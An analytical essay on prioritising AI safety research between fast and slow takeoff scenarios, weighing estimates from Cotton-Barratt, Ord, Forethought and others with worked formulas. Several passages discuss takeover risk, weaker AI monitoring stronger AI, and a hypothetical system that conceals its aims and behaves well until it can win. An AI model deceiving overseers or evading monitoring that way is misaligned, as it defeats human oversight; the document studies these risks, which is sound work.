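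The other assumption is that one person's work leaves everyone else's unchanged. In his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt examined what happens with and without this assumption, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the following fifty years. His formula also included a term for how relevant present work would be, since people can see more clearly what a nearby scenario will require.

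| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work to AI soon, relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total effort if AI comes later, relative to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Effort to date on AI later, relative to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives $0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3$. So extra work on early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work on later AI, although the median colleague thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

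In a second model, Cotton-Barratt supposed that research attracts more research, so if somebody increases the work done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been all the way to the danger point. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same however large the total becomes, so we divide by the effort to date. The comparison becomes $0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier AI. In the takeoff example, if the gradual case has had three times as much work as the fast case so far, work on the gradual case is about 13 times as valuable, even if that case will eventually receive 100 times as much effort.

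Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. He concluded that neither scenario was better by several orders of magnitude, and that the field might be putting too little into the early one. His colleagues disagreed so much that swapping one person's estimates for another's could have reversed the result. With all the lowest estimates in the first model, work on early AI is worth about an eighth as much as work on later AI; with all the highest, it is worth about 150 times as much. The estimates are also more than a decade old, and many forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier. The comparison of the two models remains more useful than the estimates. A project whose main benefit is to bring people into the field should be judged by effort to date, while total effort by the danger point is a more accurate basis for judging a project that attacks the problem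 directly.

### When others would do the work anyway

In an online debate about takeoff, one participant complained that people were planning for a slow takeoff because they found a fast one hopeless. The participant argued that we live in one specific world, and if survival is hard there, it is better to attempt the hard thing than to hope for an easier world. Another participant replied that nobody knows which world this is, and gave an example. Suppose a slow takeoff has a probability of 80% and a fast one 20%. Strategy A works half the time in the slow world and never in the fast one, while strategy B works 5% of the time in either. Strategy A gives an overall chance of survival of $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$, against 5% for B, so A is much better.

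For someone who is choosing on behalf of everybody, and can choose only one strategy, this is correct. An individual has to ask a different question, because other people may carry out strategy A whatever that individual does. Let $q$ be the probability that they will. Assume that a second attempt at A adds nothing to the first, and that whether B works is independent of whether A does. The individual's contribution is then

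$$\text{choosing A: } 0.4(1 - q) \qquad\qquad \text{choosing B: } 0.05 - 0.02q$$

The first expression falls to zero as $q$ approaches one, since A will happen anyway. The second falls only slightly, because B is redundant only in slow worlds where A has already succeeded. If there is a 95% chance that others will supply A, choosing A adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival and choosing B adds about 3. B is now the better choice, even though how well each strategy works and how likely each world is have not changed.

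The ranking flips only when $q$ exceeds about 92%. At 90%, A is still ahead, by 4 points to 3.2. A second team working on A would usually add something by finding the first team's mistakes or trying another approach, which raises the threshold. A probability of around 70% that others will do the work is therefore a weak reason to turn to the long shot. The threshold is much easier to reach for a popular strategy with established funders and hundreds of researchers.

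### Work that helps in several scenarios

Much AI safety work does not belong to one scenario. A method for detecting whether an AI system is secretly sabotaging the research it was assigned would be useful in a takeoff of six months and in one of ten years. The value of such work is the sum of its values in each scenario:

$$\text{value} = \sum_i p_i \times V_i \times \frac{k_i}{R_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the scenarios and $k_i$ is the tractability of this kind of work in scenario $i$.

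In the illustrative table, a specialised researcher-year was worth 29 in a million for the fast takeoff and 12 in a million for the gradual trajectory. A year of general work would be worth about 40 in a million if it were as effective as specialised work in both scenarios. General work is likely to be somewhat less effective in each, but it is still the best choice if it retains more than about 71% of the specialised effect.

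Spillover from one scenario to the other matters in the same way. If research on gradual trajectories had 60% of the effect in a fast takeoff that specialised research would have, it would be worth $12 + 0.6 \times 29 \approx 29$ in a million, about the same as research on the fast takeoff itself. Whether 60% is realistic depends on the work. Slow legislation would help little in a fast takeoff, while better ways of testing each new system against the previous one would keep much more of their effect.

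There is a similar dispute about work aimed at different arrival dates. Some researchers think that work aimed at early AI transfers well to later AI and that work aimed at later AI transfers less well to early AI, partly because designing for a world that resembles the present is easier. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill suggest that one mechanism is the research community built by direct work on early AI, which can move on to other problems if AI comes later. Sceptics reply that preparing for early AI can also do harm. AI developers have cited the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon as a reason to be at the frontier themselves, and have then advanced it. If so, the later-AI term in the sum may be negative for work aimed at early AI.

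### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Taylor and MacAskill wrote their note in January 2026 in response to a common argument about timelines, meaning how long it will be until powerful AI arrives. The argument is that people should concentrate on very short timelines because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk that AI systems take over is higher. Taylor and MacAskill separate the probability of a scenario from a strategy's leverage, which is everything in the formula above except $p$. They estimate only differences in leverage, so their results don't show which scenario is more likely.

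One comparison uses three scenarios, in which AI systems do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of the leading American companies very probably reaches this point first, software improvements drive very rapid progress, and governments have done little to prepare. By 2035, the leading companies may be different, China may be ahead, and society has had a decade to get used to AI at its present level or better. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI has long been part of ordinary economic life.

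The authors distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to reduce the risk of AI takeover, and the value of doing so is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to improve the futures in which no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, includes a formula for the two together:

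$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of avoiding takeover and $K$ is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale from 0 (as bad as takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript $b$ marks what happens by default, and $x$ marks what happens with the best use of one's resources. The first term is the gain from lower takeover risk, and the second is the gain from better futures. If $P$ is 0.7 and $K$ is 0.2, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.002 to expected value, while raising $K$ by 0.01 adds 0.007. Whether raising $K$ is the better target depends on how hard it is compared with lowering takeover risk.

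To estimate $K$, the authors assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible. They then multiply the probabilities of avoiding four obstacles, each conditional on avoiding takeover and the earlier obstacles. The table below gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
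| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or of compromise between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future without takeover, $K$ | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

"Extreme concentration of power" means fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's estimate of this risk depends on the scenario's date. In the 2027 scenario, she gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and the United States 85%. She puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China dominates and 22% if the United States does. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. By 2035, China's chance of dominance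 rises to 30%, but the risk of a coup in a dominant United States falls to 10%, because takeoff is probably slower and the world better prepared. By 2045, China's chance is 50%, which outweighs any further improvement in the United States.

A 2035 future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much as a 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. A person who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to reduce it by more than about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have higher leverage there. Someone who also thinks the 2035 scenario is three times as likely should prefer to work on the 2027 one only if they can reduce risk there by roughly four to five times as much.

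The paper also reports that 2035 beats 2045 by a factor of 1.93 on Taylor's figures and 1.58 on MacAskill's. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower her factor to about 1.75 but leave the order of the three dates unchanged.

The remaining factor is how much people can reduce the risk. Later dates give resources more time to grow. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, according to the paper, and eight years at those rates would multiply its resources by about two to six. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to act, and the risk is probably lower, leaving less for any one person to remove.

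The balance between these considerations depends on what a person has to offer. On a short timeline, researchers and policy experts who already know the field can start at once, while newcomers would barely finish training. The authors think these experts could plausibly achieve enough extra risk reduction to make 2027 the better target. Funders, however, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. With more time they can build up organisations gradually, and a slower takeoff might let them pay for large amounts of work by human-level AI systems under human control. The authors recommend that funders who want to prevent takeover target dates closer to 2035.

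For work on improving futures without takeover, they tentatively recommend focusing on long timelines, around 2045. Such work helps only if humanity avoids takeover, which they think is more likely with more time. They are unsure whether longer timelines would also make the improvements easier. People would understand the problems better by 2045, but those who now worry about AI risk would probably have less influence over the leading projects, especially if those projects were government-run or in China.

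The authors put little trust in their own numbers. They call the note rough research, describe several inputs as "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the 2027 future look the most valuable. Before the calculation, they thought later dates would probably mean better futures. They changed their minds mainly because they had underestimated how much China's prospects improve with time. They consider their main contribution the conceptual point that the value of averting takeover depends on what comes afterwards.

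The differences between Taylor and MacAskill support that modesty. MacAskill's estimates of $K$ are between about a fifth and a third of Taylor's, chiefly because he thinks it much less likely that people with good enough values will have power. Each applies the same standards to all three dates, so much of this disagreement cancels out in the ratios, and 1.29 and 1.54 are closer together than the estimates behind them. The similarity of the ratios is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

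### From arrival dates to takeoff speeds

Taylor and MacAskill compare dates of arrival, whereas the argument from tractability compares speeds of takeoff. An early takeoff could be gradual, and a late one could be over in weeks. They do expect earlier takeoffs to be faster. They distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design, and chip production. AI is likely to automate the faster loops first, so an early takeoff would probably run on a fast one. If each improvement in AI is hard to make, takeoff also starts later and proceeds more slowly. But a correlation between date and speed is not enough to turn a ratio between 2035 and 2027 into a ratio between gradual and fast takeoffs.

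Some of the reasons behind the estimates concern speed and apply directly. In a fast takeoff, institutions have less warning, a single company or government is more likely to pull far ahead, and a coup is easier. Several safety methods use trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones, and these work less well when each generation is far more capable than the last. This gives some support to the argument from tractability, because it suggests that familiar methods achieve less in a fast takeoff. Other reasons apply only to dates, such as China's growing share of chip production and how closely safety researchers are now connected to the leading companies. The advice to direct workers rests partly on these reasons about dates, so citing it as evidence that a fast takeoff is tractable would be a mistake.

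The idea of leverage carries over, as do the advice to consider one's own resources and the point about what follows a successful effort. That last point affects the worked example, which assumed equal stakes in the two scenarios. If a fast takeoff tends to leave power in fewer hands, averting an AI takeover there saves a less valuable future, and $V$ should be lower for the fast case. To gauge the effect, suppose that a gradual future is better than a fast one by the same factor that Taylor and MacAskill each found between 2035 and 2027. The gradual case would then have to attract about 52 times as much effort as the fast one using Taylor's factor, or about 62 times using MacAskill's, rather than 40 times, before the next researcher should choose the fast case. That shift is modest compared with the uncertainty about the effort itself, on which even well-informed people could easily disagree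 by a factor of ten.

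## The case for concentrating on gradual trajectories

The worked example in the previous section assumed that research on a gradual trajectory is ten times as tractable as research on a fast takeoff. People who want to concentrate on gradual trajectories need some such ratio to be right, and they have concrete reasons to think it is. On a gradual trajectory, researchers can test their methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones and find errors while there is still time to correct them. Institutions have time to adopt good ideas, and weaker AI systems can help with the work. All of this makes a good outcome more likely, but it doesn't always make an extra year of research more valuable, which also matters to a group choosing its next project.

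### Why feedback makes research more productive

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, prefers a slow takeoff partly because it gives "more time to figure out empirically how to solve the safety problem". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes him and reconstructs OpenAI's reasoning without fully endorsing it.

Suppose researchers have ten methods for keeping an AI system honest, and only one would work on a dangerous system. A blind choice would be right 10% of the time. If they first test each method on a weaker system, where the good method passes 90% of the time and a bad one 20%, a method that passes has a one in three chance of being the good one. But if the dangerous system is so different that the tests reveal nothing about it, the chance stays at 10% however many tests they run. Results are more likely to carry over in a gradual trajectory, because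 each generation resembles the last.

The chance to correct errors has a less obvious effect. If a method works with probability $s$ on each attempt, and people notice and survive every failure, the probability of success within $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

If a year of research raises $s$ from 10% to 15%, the gain with a single attempt is 5 percentage points. With three attempts, overall success rises from 27.1% to 38.6%, a gain of 11.5 points. But if the same year raises $s$ from 50% to 60%, the gain is 10 points with one attempt and only about 6 with three. A small improvement is worth more with three attempts than with one only if the method works less than about 42% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore make research on hard problems more valuable and research on easy problems less valuable, because trial and error would probably solve the easy ones anyway.

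Gradual trajectories also make it valuable to notice failures. If a method works half the time and can be retried once when somebody notices it has failed, raising the chance of noticing from 40% to 80% raises overall success from 60% to 70%. In a takeoff too fast for a second attempt, the same improvement would leave success at 50%.

The value of a discovery is proportional to the chance that people will use it, and that chance is higher when institutions have more time to act. Regulation often responds to events, and engineers need time to make a safety method cheaper. Companies might readily accept a method that adds 1% to the cost of training, but they would probably not accept one that needs a hundred times the computation and three more years of testing. If the chance of adoption is 60% in a takeoff of several years and 6% in one of several weeks, the same discovery is worth ten times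 as much in the slower takeoff, which alone would justify the ratio in the worked example.

Help from weaker AI systems could be the largest benefit of a gradual trajectory. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring a takeoff by how much useful alignment work people get done during it, and gives the example of automation that makes every computer scientist a hundred times as effective. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI reasons that building an AI assistant for alignment research is much easier than solving alignment, and that judging such research is much easier than doing it.

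Under logarithmic returns, however, this help makes an extra year of ordinary human research less valuable. If AI systems contribute the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-years, one more person doing the same kind of work adds little. Someone who makes the systems' work 1% more useful, perhaps by finding a better way to catch their mistakes, adds the equivalent of 100 researcher-years. So the prospect of AI assistance is mainly a reason to work on supervising and checking the research that AI systems do.

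### Systems that behave well until they can win

Yudkowsky's main objection, which he made in an online debate about takeoff speeds (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), is that the most important test results will be misleading. He imagined an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It expects to be caught if it misbehaves, so it waits and behaves well. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything has no such reason to wait. A small increase in capability has then changed the behaviour completely, and the operators have recorded only good behaviour up to that point.

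Every test takes place under conditions that differ somewhat from actual use, so a difference between weak and strong AI systems doesn't by itself show that test results won't carry over. A machine built and tested in America usually works in Australia. Critics need to identify which difference would cause the failure. Deception is a good candidate, because a deceptive system's behaviour in a test depends on whether it could get away with misbehaving. Many other differences between weak and strong systems may be harmless.

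Some critics answer that too many things will change for researchers to anticipate them all. Suppose two dozen things change when AI systems become capable of taking over. Even if researchers saw early signs of twelve and foresaw another six, which would be a remarkable achievement, nobody would have prepared for the remaining six. Whether that is fatal depends on how many of the six matter and whether the safeguards overlap, neither of which the example specifies.

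The objection is a reason to think research on gradual trajectories is less tractable than its supporters claim, but not that research on a fast takeoff is more tractable. Researchers in a fast takeoff face the same change in incentives, with fewer early signs. The tenfold ratio may shrink, but the objection gives no reason to expect it to reverse.

### What Christiano recommended, and what has happened since

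Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which helped persuade many researchers to expect a gradual takeoff, is mainly about the period before superintelligent AI exists. He expected AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year to arrive earlier, probably by some years, than AI that could make it grow by 100%. The most powerful AI would therefore "emerge in a world where crazy stuff is already happening".

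In that world, people recognise that AI is transforming society well before it can kill them. Researchers have some time to experiment with different approaches to safety, and policymakers have time to respond. But all this would happen within a few years and amid rapid change, and Christiano thought people could easily fail unless they had prepared in advance.

*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI* applies this to the choice of projects. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so people who worry about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research. In a slow one, many alignment problems first appear in ordinary products, and companies assign large teams to them. In that case, researchers today should look for the parts of the problem that won't be "taken care of by default". For example, developers would surely use existing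 AI systems to help evaluate new ones, even if no one had proposed it as a safety method. But they might not take the idea as far as safety requires, so early research could help there.

A group that follows this advice has to predict what companies will notice, and when. An easy experiment can still be a poor choice if a company would have run it a year later for commercial reasons.

By 2021, Christiano had made his forecast more specific. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and thought that Codex, OpenAI's coding model at the time, was not yet useful. He expected AI eventually to double the overall speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit within a year. So even on the view most closely associated with gradual takeoff, the final stage could be a fast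 takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement.

Part of this forecast has held up well. Five years later, Anthropic says that AI systems already do part of its research. Some people now say that takeoff has begun, because existing systems have abilities that most people once thought would require human-level general intelligence. The larger economic changes have not happened yet, including a doubling of world output within four years, which was Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

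The argument for working on gradual trajectories is now stronger in one way, because researchers can experiment on the intermediate systems that Christiano could only predict. It has also lost some force, because some of the time he wanted people to spend preparing has passed.

### Problems that cannot wait

Some people who expect a continuous takeoff argue that if AI systems are only ever slightly better than their predecessors, developers can use older systems to monitor newer ones and shut down any that misbehave. A failure would then look more like a failed product launch than a seizure of power. But they add that if people can handle most problems as they arise, early effort should go to the problems they can't handle that way, which should worry anyone choosing projects by how feasible they are today.

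The case for gradual trajectories contains a tension, because a problem is easiest to study once it has appeared in existing systems, and by then other people are likely to be working on it too. The problems that most need early work may be hard to run experiments on.

There are several candidates:

- Developers cannot recall an AI system once thousands of people have downloaded it and can run it on their own computers.
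- Early design choices can last for decades. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and programs still have security holes as a result.
- Institutions can lock in. Whoever gains money or authority under the first set of rules for AI will probably defend those rules, even if they turn out to be bad ones.
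- Hospitals, power grids and government offices may come to depend on AI systems that they can't withdraw without serious harm.
- Treaties and scientific agreement take years to develop, so people may need to start before the evidence seems urgent.

Dependence on AI is a useful gradual trajectory to test. It deserves early effort only if it would become hard to reverse before the harm is obvious, early work could change it, and that work would still be relevant when it is needed.

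History suggests that it meets the first condition. Governments restricted the pesticide DDT after it had visibly caused harm, nearly wiping out several bird species. Armies gave up chemical weapons that worked poorly against a prepared enemy, and airships were already losing to aeroplanes when people abandoned them. By contrast, no major nuclear power has cut its arsenal enough to lose its deterrent. People seem reluctant to give up a very useful technology before its danger has materialised. An AI system that runs a power grid well but might be concealing its aims would be such a technology.

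Early work could probably change this. A law might require operators of essential services to keep, and regularly practise, a way of running them without AI. That is fairly cheap while staff still know how to do the job by hand, but much more expensive ten years after they have left.

Relevance is the most doubtful condition. A takeoff that transforms the economy may eliminate the agencies and companies that a law was written for. Detailed rules about particular AI products would probably fail for this reason. A general requirement to be able to operate without AI is more likely to stay relevant, because it doesn't depend on what the systems look like. So dependence on AI deserves some early effort, but the work is legal and organisational, and its results are harder to test than those of an experiment on a language model.

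### Whether a three-year window changes the conclusion

A group of AI safety researchers debated online in 2025 what would follow if AI stayed near human level for about three years before becoming far superhuman. One participant thought this would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely. During that time, people could study AI systems roughly as good as humans at software engineering, machine learning research and computer security, and use them for safety work under close supervision.

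Another participant thought such windows were too hard to model with any confidence. Stories in which people use the window to save themselves seemed far-fetched to this participant, who thought it would be better to steer towards a pause in AI development than to try to improve the odds within the window.

The first participant replied that leaving the window out was a mistake even if it did not change the recommendation. Someone who fears that America will be invaded, but doesn't know on which coast, may want a larger army either way. Warning people specifically about the east coast would still be misleading.

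The length of the window depends on when one starts counting. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson forecasts a window of up to four years counting from AI that can do 20% of the work, or less than one year counting from full automation. For much of the longer window, AI systems would still be unable to do most of the work.

A shorter window might be enough. One participant in the 2025 exchange thought it plausible that AI systems would be very helpful for safety research for at least six months to a year before takeoff became too fast for them to keep up. A sceptic replied that the same systems would also speed up capabilities research, and that nobody had shown they would help safety research as much or that less safety work remained.

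Suppose the chance of takeover is 90% without a window and 30% with one, and that a pause would prevent takeover entirely. Raising the chance of a pause by one percentage point would reduce takeover risk by 0.9 points without the window and by 0.3 points with it. So if the participant who gave the estimate of a third is right, a pause is worth a third as much with the window as without it. A pause could still be the better goal. Research within the window would have to lower the risk from 30% to 29.7% to match a one-point increase in the chance of a pause, and which is easier depends on politics as well as on the research.

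The difficulty of modelling the window is a weak reason to prefer a pause, because the value of a pause depends on what follows it, which is also hard to predict. If governments banned large training runs while companies kept accumulating chips, capabilities might jump when the ban ended. Christiano thought in 2021 that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

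The two strategies may also support each other. Leading companies might agree to slow down after an evaluation reveals a dangerous capability, and researchers need near-human systems to run that evaluation. Developing such tests could therefore help researchers use the window and make a pause more likely.

### How a slow takeoff could still go badly

A slow takeoff could still be dangerous, so there is reason to work on it. Takeoff speed affects several kinds of danger, and a faster takeoff does not make all of them worse.

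| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the danger | One sudden step, which may prompt people to demand proof of safety first | Many small steps, each of which seems harmless |
| Control over AI projects | A single small team may gamble on everyone's behalf | Outsiders have time to intervene, but rivals have time to compete |
| Learning from weaker systems | Little chance to do so | Much more chance, if people keep checking |
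| State of society | Much as it is today | Possible mass unemployment and unrest, which could make existing plans useless |
| After the first safe AI | It may be able to prevent unsafe ones | Many projects continue, and any of them could go wrong |

Small steps can add up to a large risk. If each of fifty successive systems has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is about 39%, which is higher than the chance from a single leap with a 30% risk. Engineers who move in small steps should be better at catching mistakes, but only if they examine every step. Before the first nuclear test, physicists investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and physicists at the European laboratory CERN later examined fears about their particle collider. Both projects had an obvious moment to stop and check, which a gradual trajectory may never have.

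Years of good results could also make people careless. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent suspects a trap when the opponent seems to blunder, but hardly anyone checks a calculator's arithmetic by hand. If people come to treat AI systems like calculators, they will miss occasional wrong answers, including deliberate ones.

Competition can make this worse. AI systems that cannot take over will mostly follow instructions even if their goals are bad, so they will be profitable. Each company that deploys more of them earns a great deal and adds only slightly to the danger. Nobody can predict when the combined power of these systems will be too great to control. Safe systems also have to compete with unsafe ones already on the market, which is another reason to look for cheap safety methods.

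The record of collective restraint is mixed. Countries dealt fairly successfully with acid rain but have not prevented large changes to the global environment. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to limit potentially dangerous work on recombinant DNA until they knew more, but their field was small and had far less money at stake than the AI industry does.

On balance, a slow takeoff still seems safer because people have more chances to notice mistakes and respond. The extra time will help only if somebody builds the tests, fallback procedures and institutions that let people use it to make better decisions. There is plenty of useful work to do on gradual trajectories, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect much more of it to happen later without any extra effort today.

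## The case that early work counts most for a fast takeoff

If takeoff is slow, companies and governments will probably pay for far more safety research than anyone does today as they see AI transform society, so one researcher's work now may add little to the eventual total. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, advised people doing technical safety research to concentrate on fast takeoffs, even though they thought a slow takeoff was the better outcome and wanted people to push for one.

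### The argument step by step

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasoning about research has five steps:

1. Researchers today don't know what form powerful AI will take, so some of their work may turn out to be irrelevant. During a slow takeoff they would have a much better idea, which could make their work several times more valuable.
2. During a slow takeoff, concern about AI would spread through society, perhaps until support for safety work matched or exceeded support for work on climate change. That could bring hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before.
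3. This later work can do most of what earlier work would have done.
4. An extra unit of work has less effect when the total is larger.
5. So today's research should focus on fast takeoffs, where the total will be small.

Later work is better aimed and there is more of it, and these two advantages multiply. Suppose people do 100 researcher-years of safety work before takeoff, and a slow takeoff adds another 20,000, each three times as useful. The slow case then receives the equivalent of 60,100 of today's researcher-years, or 601 times as much as the fast case. In the earlier worked example, the two cases broke even when the slow case received 40 times as much work as the fast one. With the same odds and tenfold difference in tractability, a ratio of 601 makes work on the fast case about 15 times as valuable as work on the slow case.

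The result is sensitive to how much work comes before takeoff. If that work totals 2,000 researcher-years and society's response stays the same size, the ratio falls to 31 and the gradual case becomes slightly better to work on. Safety research has grown a great deal since 2014, and that growth counts in both scenarios. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument therefore weakens as the field grows, unless the later response grows too.

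Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave different advice on strategy because strategic choices, such as which kind of AI to encourage, can affect the speed of takeoff. A researcher designing a safety method can usually take that speed as given. Their example was neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than a system with a clearer internal structure, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But because it is hard to understand, it may also be bad at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They thought this might be reason enough to prefer it. They also worried that warnings about the power of self-improvement could encourage people to build self-improving systems.

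### Whether the later work arrives in time

Safety work done during a slow takeoff helps only if it comes before the danger point, which may be well before the end of the takeoff. Christiano said in an interview that people might "permanently have sunk the ship" a year or two before AI made human labour obsolete. The interview is quoted in the discussion under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a forum post replying to Hanson. If safety work doubles every year during an eight-year takeoff, about three quarters of it happens in the last two years. Excluding that work would cut the ratio in the example from 601 to about 150, which still favours work on the fast case.

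Some work also takes time however many people do it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledged that working in sequence has advantages over working in parallel, but expected the quantity of later work to outweigh them. A commenter on the post was less optimistic, and guessed that a software project's output grows with the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. Using base-ten logarithms, ten programmers working for ten years would produce 10 units, while a thousand programmers working for one year would produce only 3, even though they work ten times as many hours in total. Another commenter compared alignment to the discovery of general relativity, saying that fifty Einsteins would not have made it fifty times as fast.

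The rule may be too pessimistic for a problem that needs a single breakthrough. If many small teams try independently, doubling the number of teams nearly doubles the chance that at least one succeeds, as long as that chance is low. The participant who proposed the programming rule also made this point, and gave public-key encryption as an example of a breakthrough that a small team can make. Late money is therefore more likely to make up for lost time if the remaining work is a search for one idea than if it is a long chain of steps.

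A participant in the same discussion pointed out that waiting can make sense even in a fast takeoff, if people get enough warning and can move resources quickly enough. A six-month takeoff that follows five years of public alarm might receive more safety work than a six-year takeoff that nobody takes seriously until the end. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument therefore applies to scenarios with little warning, and a takeoff's speed is only a rough guide to how much warning people will get.

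### What early work does that later work cannot

Ord examined the timing of work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He found that some work is better done late, because people see the problem more clearly by then. Other work is more valuable early, such as choosing a field's direction, recruiting people and improving the skills and methods of those already in it. He recommended putting more effort into these early tasks over the following decade.

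So preparing for a slow takeoff can still be a good reason to work now. Someone who trains ten researchers in time adds to the later work instead of competing with it. This fits Cotton-Barratt's second model of funding, in which early effort attracts more effort. It also means that the advice to focus on a fast takeoff applies only to direct technical research, which is how he and Ord framed their conclusion.

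Hanson objects that people can build a field much too early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to found a field for preventing nuclear war. They would know nothing useful about the problem, and their field would have to survive for centuries before anyone needed it. He accepted that building a field can be worthwhile if people will need it in about the time it takes to build. His example therefore counts against early field-building only if AI is very far away, as he believed.

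### Whether early work can be aimed at a fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord used the difficulty of directing today's work as a reason to prefer a slow takeoff. But this difficulty also affects research on a fast takeoff, which has to be done while it is still hard to tell what will be relevant. If a project has a 50% chance of being relevant to a gradual trajectory and a 5% chance of being relevant to a fast takeoff, that alone makes a tenfold difference in tractability.

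Their own essay shows how hard it is to target safety work early. In 2014 they described a community that gave much of its attention to designing highly intelligent systems through recursive self-improvement, and they discussed imitating the brain as an alternative. Developers have since built their leading systems by training them first on enormous amounts of human text. Forethought suggests that this may make current AI unusually safe, because a system trained this way gains a deep understanding of human values that later training can draw on. A safety method designed in 2014 for a machine without that understanding might have solved a problem that developers no longer had in that form.

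Having to guess what the system will be like makes early work on a fast takeoff less valuable, but there may be no one to do the work later. In a slow takeoff, others might correct a wrong guess once they see the system. Early work on a fast takeoff can therefore be worth doing even with a 5% chance of being relevant, as long as it would actually help if it is relevant.

### How uncertainty about difficulty affects the answer

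In 2017 a commenter asked whether the advice depends on how likely people are to solve alignment at each speed of takeoff, and linked to a graph of how the chance of success might rise with effort. If the curve is flat at first and steep in the middle, a scenario that receives very little work could be on the flat part, where an extra researcher achieves almost nothing.

Cotton-Barratt replied that this calls for only a modest adjustment. None of the arguments about the difficulty of alignment seemed very robust to him, so he preferred to spread his probabilities over a wide range of difficulties. He thought the commenter's curve was plausible if the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so that each step along it multiplies effort by the same factor. In that case, an extra unit of work probably has more effect towards the left of the curve than in the middle.

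A simple formula shows why. Let $R$ be total effort and $R_0$ the effort that gives an even chance of success, and suppose that

$$P(R) = \frac{R}{R + R_0}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{dP}{dR} = \frac{R_0}{(R + R_0)^2}$$

On a logarithmic effort axis, $P$ is an S-shaped curve with its middle at $R_0$. The curve looks flat on the left because each step there represents little effort. But an extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by $0.83/R_0$ when total effort is a tenth of $R_0$, and by only $0.25/R_0$ when it equals $R_0$.

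This depends on wide uncertainty about how hard the problem is. The curve becomes steeper if people know the difficulty more precisely. With $P = R^2/(R^2 + R_0^2)$, an extra unit of effort adds about $0.2/R_0$ at a tenth of $R_0$ and $0.5/R_0$ at $R_0$, so it now adds more in the scenario that already gets more effort. Cotton-Barratt accepted that someone could reasonably believe in a curve that is S-shaped on a linear axis, but only with a very good understanding of the problem and justified confidence in that understanding. People who call safety work for a fast takeoff hopeless are claiming to know that it needs far more effort than it will get. They undermine that claim if they also say that hardly anybody understands the problem.

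Another commenter on the essay thought a fast takeoff too unlikely to focus research on, and suggested that the first people to shape how society approaches a slow takeoff might have unusual influence. The reply was that the choice depends on both how likely each scenario is and how much leverage people have in it. Hanson also thinks a sudden explosion unlikely, and argues that if AI develops gradually, most of the work should wait.

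### Hanson's argument for waiting

Hanson agrees that people should work early if a single AI system is going to explode in ability without warning. If nobody knows when it will happen or can influence it afterwards, the only safe time to prepare is now. In the 2019 interview he called this "a perfectly plausible argument given that scenario". He did not rule the scenario out, but he thought Yudkowsky and others overestimated its probability.

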